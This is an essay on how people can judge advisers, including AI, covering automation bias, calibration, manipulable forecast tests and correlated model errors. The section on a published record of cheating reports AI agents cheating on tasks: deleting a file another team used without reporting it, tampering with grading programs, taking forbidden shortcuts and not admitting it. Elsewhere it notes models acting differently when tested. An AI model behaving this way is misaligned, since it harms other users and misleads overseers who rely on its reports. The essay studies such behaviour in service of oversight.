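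Three of the experiments also paid some participants ten cents for a right answer and took away ten cents for a wrong one, while answering "I don't know" cost nothing. With AI available, payment raised accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, and people who could choose whether to ask for advice asked for it less often. But "I don't know" responses rose by at most 6 points, to no more than 8 per cent. In the first of these experiments, paid participants with AI got 17 per cent of questions right and answered "I don't know" to 2 per cent, an average loss of about 6 cents a question. Those without AI lost about 1 cent a question, so both groups would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

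Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get wrong. If the advice had been good, giving up "I don't know" would have been sensible, and the experiments couldn't have separated the effect of having an answer available from the benefit of a correct one. The experiments show that people will answer instead of saying "I don't know" when a machine offers a plausible answer, even if that answer is worthless.

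The study doesn't show how much accuracy people lose in ordinary use. Newer models the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest question. Participants used to getting good answers about films may also have had good reason to trust this model. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they do, most people would benefit most of the time, but they would struggle to notice when the AI was wrong.

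### Clinicians given wrong advice

Doctors' knowledge of their cases gives them some protection against wrong advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. The model's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 per cent when it was right and reduced it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady when the model was wrong. Medical students deferred more to wrong advice than experienced doctors did.

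Other experiments have also found large losses among doctors. Researchers use the term *automation bias* for people's tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

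For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group with no planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations were equally useful to both groups, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The training didn't prevent this loss, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

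Early success may make the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and the most experienced readers' from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Because every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much they contributed to the fall.

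Doctors also respond to signs that an answer has support. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, looked at an AI's answer with its cited sources, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

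The physicians also rated whether the sources supported the AI's answer. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source supported it. These numbers are small, and the same physicians made the ratings and the decisions, so those the AI had already convinced may have read its sources more generously. Even so, reviewers often advise each other to check citations, and here apparent support from a citation was associated with giving up correct answers.

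The trials differ too much to give a single estimate of how often doctors follow bad advice. Researchers also planted errors far more often than a good clinical system would make. A doctor who sees one error in a hundred cases might do better than these participants because she has more reason to trust the system overall, or worse because she has stopped checking for errors.

### Do people and AI do better together?

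A reviewer improves on an adviser only if she correctly judges which advice to reject. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23).

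The average hides a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

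Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. I find this plausible, and it is discouraging for anyone reviewing a more capable adviser, because the reviewer is always worse at the task than the adviser, like the people reading hotel reviews. Showing reviewers the AI's confidence may not help, since it made no significant difference across these experiments.

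In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They had AI agents find the papers and extract the results, and checked samples of 30 papers by hand at each stage. Across 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, people working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons bear on the second result, because most experiments never measured the AI by itself. The evidence is also mixed, since the earlier analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 (*Confirmation bias*, 2025).

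*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that shows the shortfall in medicine. In it, 50 physicians scored 76 per cent with a language model and 74 per cent without one, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. These scores don't prove that the physicians should have been left out, because an average counts every error equally, whereas a hospital may keep a doctor in the process mainly to catch the rare recommendation that would kill someone.

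### Which remedies have worked?

Researchers have tried several ways to help people rely on advice more selectively. The most common is to provide explanations, but these mostly failed in the experiments on reading arguments, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which explanations didn't help 457 clinicians recognise a biased model. The other methods had rather different effects, measured on different tasks and scales.

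| Remedy | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's general accuracy plus a warning signal for each case | 72 physicians | Diagnostic score up 7.6 points |
| Pay and immediate feedback | 450 people solving puzzles | Overriding of wrong answers up from 20.0% to 42.3% |
| Pay and penalties without feedback | Three experiments on film questions | Accuracy with a wrong AI up 5 to 7 points |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's advice | 70 clinicians | Score 3 points lower than when the AI went first, a difference that chance could explain |

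The result for disclosure and warnings comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial in which three of six ChatGPT recommendations contained errors. Physicians in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, which the researchers derived by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. The gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

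The trial did not test the general accuracy figure and the traffic light separately. Of the two, only the traffic light can direct a reviewer to a particular recommendation that may be bad. But models often share errors, so a bad recommendation could get a green light if the three raters make the same error as the adviser. Errors that researchers plant may also be easier for other models to catch than errors the adviser makes on its own.

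Deciding before seeing the advice makes sense, because a person who has written down her own answer can see when the advice conflicts with it. Columbia DBMI reports that in the skin experiment people, even physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. But *From tool to teammate*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, found no clear benefit from deciding first in a randomised trial. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave theirs first, compared with 75 per cent using conventional resources alone.

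The AI in that trial scored 87 per cent by itself, so a procedure that makes people defer to it more will usually raise their scores. The trial therefore didn't test whether people resist bad advice. The study by Chanda and colleagues is more informative on that question. The physicians in it all committed to an answer first, but they still gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the AI contradicted it with a wrong one.

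Everett and colleagues also found that the AI seemed to anchor on clinicians' diagnoses, which someone using a chat system could easily miss. When clinicians gave their diagnoses first, the AI's list contained all three of them in 48 per cent of the cases examined, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A reviewer who wants a second opinion should write down her view but not share it until the AI has answered. This helps little when the reviewer has no view of her own, such as a patient asking about chemotherapy doses.

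Feedback looks like the most promising of these remedies. In the puzzle experiment, the group with pay and feedback followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers and more of its right ones (92 per cent against 88). They didn't stop using the AI after seeing its errors, which the work on algorithm aversion gives a reason to worry about. However, Shaw and Nave didn't test feedback without pay, and the film experiments suggest that pay accounts for part of the improvement.

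Feedback is also possible only when someone knows the right answer soon enough for it to be useful. The puzzles came with an answer key, but a cancer patient may never learn whether the other treatment would have worked better. Reviewers can get some feedback on an AI adviser by asking it test questions with known answers, but unless it makes similar mistakes on other questions, they won't learn from the test when to distrust it.

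## Judging an adviser by its record

If somebody has kept a record of an adviser's answers, a reviewer can count how many were right and wrong instead of learning from her own mistakes whether to trust the adviser. A patient who can't follow the reasoning behind her prescription can still understand that, of the 80 patients her oncologist expected to go into remission, 61 did.

A novice can't check an adviser's esoteric claims when it makes them, but she may be able to later. Goldman's example is a predicted eclipse, which anyone can look for on the day. Similarly, "This repair will get the air conditioning working" is esoteric until somebody makes the repair, and then anyone in the room can tell whether it was true. If an adviser's claims of this kind repeatedly turn out to be true, a novice can infer that it has some way of knowing, even if she has no idea what that is.

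An adviser is unlikely to be right by luck when a question has many possible answers. Goldman's example is a doctor choosing among tens of thousands of medicines, who would hardly ever find the right one by guessing. Reviewers need a longer record for yes-or-no questions, since a guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten in a row right. Goldman also admits that novices can seldom get an adviser's record. A juror, for instance, can't leave the court to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

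### Calibration and the Brier score

Many advisers give probabilities, which a single outcome can't refute. If an oncologist gives a treatment a 70 per cent chance of working and it fails, 70 per cent may still have been the right figure. But a reviewer can check whether she is calibrated by looking at many cases and seeing whether about 70 per cent of the treatments she gave a 70 per cent chance worked.

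A calibrated adviser may still know very little. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100 per cent before each rainy day and 0 per cent before each dry one, while another says 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first is any help in deciding when to take an umbrella. Foster and Hart therefore recommend judging forecasters by the *Brier score*:

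Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The table shows six days of this weather and adds a third forecaster, who gives a 75 per cent chance of rain before rainy days and 25 per cent before dry ones.

| Forecast before rainy days | Forecast before dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
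|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The Brier score is the sum of the calibration score and the refinement score. The calibration score is the average, over all the days, of the squared gap between the forecast and the fraction of days with that forecast on which it rained. The refinement score measures how mixed the weather was among days with the same forecast. It is zero if each group of days with the same forecast was all rainy or all dry, so a low refinement score reflects an ability to tell rainy days from dry ones.

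The forecaster who says 75 or 25 per cent isn't calibrated, but she is much more useful than the one who always says 50. A reviewer who knows no meteorology can correct her forecasts by noticing that it always rains when she says 75. Foster and Hart prove that a similar correction works in general. If the reviewer replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast, the part of the Brier score that came from poor calibration disappears in the long run, whatever the weather. The correction can't repair poor refinement, because that would take knowledge the forecaster doesn't have.

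Calibration is still valuable to someone who has to act. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) considers a person who always does what would be best if the forecast were correct. If the forecasts are calibrated, then over a long period she could not have done appreciably better by responding differently to any of them. This is true however much her mistakes harm her, as long as the harm has some limit. The same forecasts can therefore serve both patients who worry more about a false acceptance and those who worry more about a false rejection.

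The Brier score also depends on how predictable the events are. If rain were as random as a coin toss, the best possible forecaster would score about 0.25, the same as the forecaster who learned nothing from the alternating weather. A reviewer therefore needs to compare a score with a baseline, such as the score of someone who always forecasts the long-run frequency of the same events.

### How much a clean record proves

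Suppose an adviser gives definite answers and has made no mistakes in *n* independent cases. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of making no mistakes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate, because an adviser with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a record.

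| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance that an adviser who errs once in 1,000 cases has a record this clean |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 97% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A record of 300 cases without a mistake supports the claim that an adviser is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, but it is little help in ruling out rarer failures. An adviser that recommends a fatal dose once in 1,000 cases would probably have the same record. A single mistake in *n* cases raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6 per cent for 300 cases.

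These figures are too favourable to the adviser if the cases resemble one another. Suppose the 300 cases are ten versions each of 30 problems, and the adviser gets either all the versions of a problem right or all of them wrong. The reviewer then has only 30 independent cases, and the bound is 10 per cent. A clean record is also weaker evidence if she chose the adviser because of it. If 20 advisers each err in 1 per cent of cases, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one makes no mistakes in 300 cases.

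When advisers learn from each other, the early luck of a few can mislead the rest for a long time. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists who tossed the same biased coin and estimated its bias. They could all see how well the others had predicted earlier tosses, and they moved their estimates towards those of the best performers. On average they became less accurate than scientists who worked alone, because some had done well early by chance and the rest copied their errors. Once everyone held similar views, their records were little help in telling who was better. Accuracy improved a great deal when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting anyone.

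### Passing a test without knowing anything

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can make herself look competent on a test that compares her average forecast with how often it rained. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a simple method. She forecasts a 50 per cent chance of rain on the first day. After that, she says 100 per cent whenever her average forecast so far is below the frequency of rain, and 0 per cent whenever it is above. After 100 days her average forecast will be within half a percentage point of the frequency of rain, even if she has been completely wrong every day since the first.

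Calibration is a harder test, because she has to match the frequency separately for each figure she uses. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that she can pass it too. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. An opponent who can predict her forecasts will beat her, for example by making it rain whenever she says less than 50 per cent and keeping it dry otherwise. But if she picks her forecasts partly at random, she can bring them as close as she likes to the observed frequencies in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

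Hart (2015) sketches a short proof in a set of lecture slides:

1. Round the forecasts, say to the nearest per cent, and fix the number of days. The game now has a finite number of possible plans.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew the opponent's plan, including any randomness in it. She could announce the true chance of rain each day and would end up roughly calibrated.
3. The minimax theorem covers finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It implies that a player who must commit to a randomised plan first can guarantee as much as one who sees the opponent's randomised plan and then responds. So the forecaster has a single randomised plan that works against every opponent.

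The proof barely depends on calibration, because its second step works for any test that passes a forecaster who announces the true probabilities. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) used the minimax theorem to extend the result to such tests. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) removed some restrictions on how the test could work.

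Their theorem applies to any test that gives its verdict within a fixed period and passes every informed forecaster with a probability of at least 95 per cent, whatever the true probabilities are. A forecaster who knows how the test works, but nothing about the weather, has a randomised strategy that passes with a probability as close to 95 per cent as she likes, for every possible sequence of weather. She can do this because the test has to pass every informed forecaster, which seems the least a fair test should do.

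More data helps only in special circumstances. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing forever, though she can delay failing for as long as she chooses. Tests of this type also require her to say in advance what she would forecast after every possible history. Real advisers usually give one forecast at a time, and then even unlimited data doesn't help. Running many calibration tests together doesn't help either, because *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster can pass all the calibration tests a computer could run.

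Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, illustrates the trick with a forecaster who must assign a probability to every possible sequence of weather over *n* days. She passes if she gave the sequence that occurs a higher probability than a fixed benchmark did. Suppose *n* is three and the benchmark treats each day as a coin toss, so each of the eight sequences has a probability of 1/8. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and gives the other seven a probability of 1/7 each.

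Since 1/7 is more than 1/8, she passes unless the weather follows the one sequence she ruled out, which has a chance of 1/8. With *n* days, her chance of passing is at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. That is 99.9 per cent for ten days, and for 20 days her chance of failing is less than one in a million. Her only prediction is that one sequence, chosen at random, won't happen.

### Ruling out some forecasts in advance

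The tester might ask for a bigger margin, for instance that the forecaster gave the observed weather at least 20 times the probability that the benchmark gave it. If the benchmark is correct, no forecaster can then pass more than one time in 20, however cleverly she randomises. But an expert who knows that the benchmark is correct, and forecasts accordingly, will always fail. Any test that screens out ignorant forecasters within a fixed period must also fail some experts.

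Pomatto's solution is to choose which experts the test may fail. The tester decides in advance which sets of probabilities are possible, called the *paradigm*, and rejects any forecast outside it. The tester then picks a benchmark very different from everything in the paradigm.

Suppose she assumes that every patient with a certain tumour has the same unknown chance of responding to a drug, independently of the others. Each forecaster must name a response rate before the trial begins. She can't use the trick from the weather example, because no single response rate makes one sequence of results impossible and all the others equally likely. The benchmark is an imaginary observer who initially considers every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely.

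If 70 of the first 100 patients respond, a forecaster who said 70 per cent passes, because that result is about nine times as likely under her forecast as under the benchmark. One who said 50 per cent fails, because the result is about 430 times less likely under her forecast than under the benchmark. Anyone who named a rate between about 60 and 79 per cent would pass, so someone guessing at random has roughly a one in five chance of passing. With 7,000 responses among 10,000 patients, the passing range narrows to between 68.6 and 71.4 per cent, and a guesser's chance falls to about 3 per cent.

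Pomatto proves that a paradigm is testable if and only if some weighted average of its forecasts is very different from each of them. The imaginary observer's forecast is such an average. If forecasters could also say "every rate is equally likely", the observer's forecast would be in the paradigm and an ignorant forecaster could copy it. Pomatto also shows that, for a given number of cases, a suitable comparison of likelihoods screens out ignorant forecasters at least as well as any other kind of test.

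The drawback is that the tester has to know something about the subject. If response rates actually change during the trial, her test will reject an expert who says so.

### Which assumptions hold for real advisers?

The impossibility theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the test and is trying to pass it. Training a model to do well on a published test may have a similar effect, even without any intent to deceive. The theorem also doesn't account for how much computation is needed to pass. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if she could solve extremely hard computational problems. This is somewhat reassuring about complicated tests, but Foster and Hart point out that some strategies for passing a calibration test are very simple.

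The theorem also assumes that the test must pass every informed forecaster, however unpredictable the world is, but a reviewer can often drop this assumption. Many tests of AI systems ask questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems, which a real expert would nearly always get right. The tester can therefore require high accuracy, and an adviser that knows no mathematics can't get 200 correct solutions by randomising its answers. The theorem is a bigger problem for records of forecasts, such as the chance of a remission or a recession.

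For those, the practical lesson is to be suspicious of calibration on its own. An adviser can be calibrated just by knowing the average. If a drug works for 30 per cent of patients, an oncologist who says "30 per cent" to everyone will be calibrated without being able to tell one patient from another. A reviewer should ask how much better the adviser did than this simple forecast on the same cases, which is a rough version of Pomatto's benchmark. (If she has two forecasters and one is informed, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that a simple test can tell which.)

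### When the record doesn't fit the case

Even an honest and accurate record describes past cases, and the present one may be harder. Suppose an adviser is right in 99 per cent of routine cases and 60 per cent of difficult ones, and 95 per cent of its cases have been routine. Overall, it has been right 97 per cent of the time. A patient who asks for advice because her own doctors are stumped has a difficult case, so the relevant figure for her is 60 per cent. A record can also understate ability. Huang notes that a top scientist may have a poor record because she takes on only very hard questions.

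Some outcomes arrive too late to help. It takes five years to find out whether an oncologist's predictions of five-year survival were right. She may not have changed much by then, but developers replace AI models within months, so a model's record on the same predictions would describe a system that few people still use. Other outcomes are never known, such as how a patient would have fared on a treatment they turned down.

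Records can also leave things out. Huang mentions that experts may prefer to share their controversial beliefs because nobody is interested in hearing the settled ones, which distorts what laypeople see. An adviser with something to sell can hide its mistakes deliberately. If it predicts "yes" to half of 3,200 people and "no" to the other half, then repeats this with only those who got the correct prediction, after five rounds 100 people will have seen it be right all five times. Each has an accurate record of what the adviser told them, but to judge it they would also need the predictions it sent to everyone else. Whether they see those depends on who compiles the record.

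An AI system's record can mislead in two further ways. If test questions and answers have leaked into a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model memorised them. A model may also behave differently than it does in ordinary use if it detects signs that it is being tested.

### Questions with known answers

A reviewer who can't wait for outcomes can build a record by mixing questions with known answers into her real ones. She marks the adviser's answers to the known questions and uses the score to estimate its accuracy on the rest. If 50 of her 1,000 questions are checks and the adviser gets all 50 right, the upper bound on its error rate is about 6 per cent. With AI advisers, checks take so little effort that she could often run thousands.

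The estimate is good only if the test questions are a fair sample of the real ones and the adviser can't tell which are which. Multiple-choice exam questions would fail both conditions if the real questions were rambling descriptions of symptoms. The reviewer also needs a correct answer key, usually from an expert, and has to keep the test questions private or replace them regularly.

Suitable checks are harder to find for an adviser that is better than every human expert. Questions that people can already answer are probably easier than the ones they need the adviser for. One way round this is to start from the answer. A programmer who plants a fault in a long program knows where it is, even if she could never have found it herself. Another way is to use unpublished results, which the adviser can't have seen. Both methods produce difficult questions, but planted faults may be easier or harder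 to find than accidental ones, and unpublished results are still results that people could reach.

### A published record of cheating

Testers can also record how an adviser behaves. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of this kind, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its 17 tests measures how often AI agents, systems that carry out tasks themselves, cheat on ordinary work. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

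*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example of cheating in which a tester asked an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Cheating also includes tampering with the program that marks the work.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
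| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be luck. The differences among the best models are less certain, because 25 scenarios is a small number. GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 0.8 per cent could mean that it cheated in one of five runs in a single scenario and never in the other 24. Gray Swan ran each version of a scenario five times, but repeats are weak evidence of how a model would behave in a new situation. Even if the scenarios are a random sample of similar situations, a model that never cheated in any of the 25 could still cheat in about a tenth of all such situations.

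Even a low rate of cheating matters because agents do so much work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents get chances to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheats 0.8 per cent of the time and gets 100 such chances in a day has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once. Ordinary work probably prompts less cheating than scenarios designed to measure it, so the true figure may be much lower.

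A good record in one respect may not carry over to another. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for not cheating, but two Google models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking ability and published how often they cheated, meaning that they took a forbidden shortcut. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 per cent for Claude 4.7 Opus, across 475 runs each. If the runs were independent, chance alone could easily explain the gap between the two GPT models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude. Most of the models wouldn't admit wrongdoing afterwards,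 so a reviewer couldn't have compiled this record by asking them.

An adviser's cheating rate affects how far a patient should trust its other scores, because a model that cheats in half its runs may have cheated to get some of those scores too. But she can't tell from the rate whether the advice about her tablets is right.

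## Comparing several advisers

A patient can also ask other oncologists about the advice she has received. Suppose she asks five whether the tablets are better for her than the infusion, and each is right about such questions 80 per cent of the time. Before asking, she thought "yes" and "no" equally likely. She can't judge anyone's reasons, so she can only count the answers.

If the five make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. A "yes" is four times as likely when the tablets are better as when they aren't (0.8 ÷ 0.2), so each "yes" multiplies the odds that they are better by four, and each "no" divides those odds by four. Five yeses give odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. Four yeses and one no give 64 to 1, and three yeses and two noes give 4 to 1, the same as a "yes" from a single oncologist.

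If four of the oncologists just repeat what the fifth thinks, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, and five yeses give odds of only 4 to 1.

The patient hears the same five yeses whether or not the advisers copied one another, but even a slight suspicion of copying greatly weakens the evidence. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that all five are repeating one opinion, the odds fall from 1,024 to 1 to about 18 to 1.

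A reviewer who puts many questions to the same five advisers can count how often all five agree without knowing any of the answers. Five independent advisers who are each right 80 per cent of the time would be unanimous on only about a third of questions, while advisers who copy one another would always be unanimous. But five independent advisers who are each right 99 per cent of the time would be unanimous on about 95 per cent of questions. Frequent agreement may therefore mean either that the advisers are copying one another or that they are very accurate.

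The patient doesn't have to follow the majority. If accepting bad advice would harm her more than rejecting good advice, she can require more advisers to say yes before she accepts it. The table assumes that the advisers are independent.

| Yeses she requires | Wrong advice she accepts | Right advice she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| All 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

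With copies, both figures are 20 per cent whichever rule she uses.

### Gurus, rumours and followers

Goldman uses two cases to argue that a novice shouldn't simply count experts. In one, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes. In the other, someone hears a rumour from four people who all heard the same story and repeated it uncritically. Because the followers always agree with the guru, they are exactly as reliable as he is, but a novice who has already heard from him gains no further evidence by hearing from them.

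He supports this with a short calculation. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a claim. The strength of their joint evidence is the product of two ratios:

- the chance that X would believe the claim if it were true, divided by the chance that X would believe it if it were false;
- the chance that Y would agree with X if the claim were true, divided by the chance that Y would agree with X if it were false.

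For the independent oncologists, both ratios are 4. If Y is a blind follower, both chances in Y's ratio are 100 per cent, so the ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only 40 per cent of the time, provided that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

A second adviser doesn't have to work alone to add evidence. A second oncologist might read the first one's notes, look for a drug interaction that her colleague could have missed, find none and agree. Her agreement is evidence because she would have been less likely to agree if the first oncologist had made a mistake. Goldman thinks that when experts are divided, novices often know too little about how likely the experts are to catch each other's mistakes to side with the larger group.

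In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) calls the idea behind these cases the *non-independence principle* and argues that it is not always true. He objects that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption, and he gives a qualified defence of weighing a view by how many experts hold it.

One reason to accept Coady's conclusion is that people often choose whom to follow. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* discusses an argument about such cases by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. In one such case, you are cheating in a logic exam and see that Chad has copied his answer from Beth. If Chad first satisfied himself that Beth is good at logic, his copying is some evidence that she is, which makes her answer a little more credible.

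Goldman's calculation is correct and can accommodate this case. Chad is more likely to copy a good logician, and a good logician is more likely to be right, so Chad's agreement is somewhat more likely when the answer is true. Coady is therefore right that an opinion can add evidence even if its holder got it from someone else, though Goldman is right that followers who would have agreed regardless add none. The evidence from Chad is limited, because if you already know exactly how good Beth is, you learn nothing new from his opinion of her.

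Barnett proposes that a further opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions you already had. This can be true even when nobody has copied anyone else. In his example, Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of others judge it by their strut. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, you should think the two equally likely, because everyone who uses the strut would give the same answer. Similarly, a million people who got the same answer from the same AI model should count for about as much as one.

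Sensible advisers can also become predictable by listening to each other. Economists call this an *information cascade*, and Coady uses their work on it to identify what is right in Goldman's principle. Suppose the five oncologists give their views in turn at a meeting, and the first two say "yes". The third privately leans towards "no", but she knows her judgment is no better than either of theirs, so she says "yes" too. The fourth and fifth do the same. If the second would have said "no" if she disagreed, the five yeses contain two independent judgments and give odds of 16 to 1. The patient could have had the benefit of all five opinions by asking each oncologist separately before the meeting.

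### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Asking one model the same question repeatedly tends to add little independent evidence. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) tested how well 28 models judged facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Taking the majority of three answers from the same model brought negligible improvement.

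Consulting different models is better, but they still share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random errors would have matched a third of the time. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since examiners write wrong options to be tempting.

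A standard formula converts shared error into an equivalent number of independent advisers:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of advisers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent advisers to 1 for copies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to models choosing the better of two responses. The last row of the table comes from the estimation tests in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*.

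| Advisers | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 30 estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.65 |

The three frontier models come from different companies, and each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. A majority vote among them was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 98 per cent if their errors had been independent.

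Suppose two models are each right 92 per cent of the time on a two-way choice, and their errors correlate at 0.56. When they agree, they are right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with over 99 per cent if their errors were independent. Agreement should therefore reassure a reviewer very little. Disagreement is a good reason to look further, because it raises the chance that the first model is wrong from 8 per cent to 50 per cent. The second model disagrees with about 40 per cent of the first one's mistakes and only 3.5 per cent of its correct answers.

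Shared errors also limit what she can gain by asking more models. Li and Hai calculate how often a majority would still be wrong with unlimited advisers, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same limit:

remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

Here p is each adviser's accuracy, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The correlation ρ is now between advisers' underlying tendencies to err, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table. Li and Hai found an average correlation of about 0.6 between open models from different families. At that correlation, if each adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority of an unlimited number of advisers would be right 86 per cent of the time, which is less often than the majority of five equally accurate independent advisers.

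Models' errors have also tended to become more alike as the models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found this across 130 models, after allowing for the agreement that higher accuracy produces by chance. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, and so did Hossain and colleagues in one of their two main comparisons. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this pattern. If 3 per cent of the "correct" answers are wrong, excellent models will seem to make the same errors on those questions, which will be a large share of their few apparent errors.

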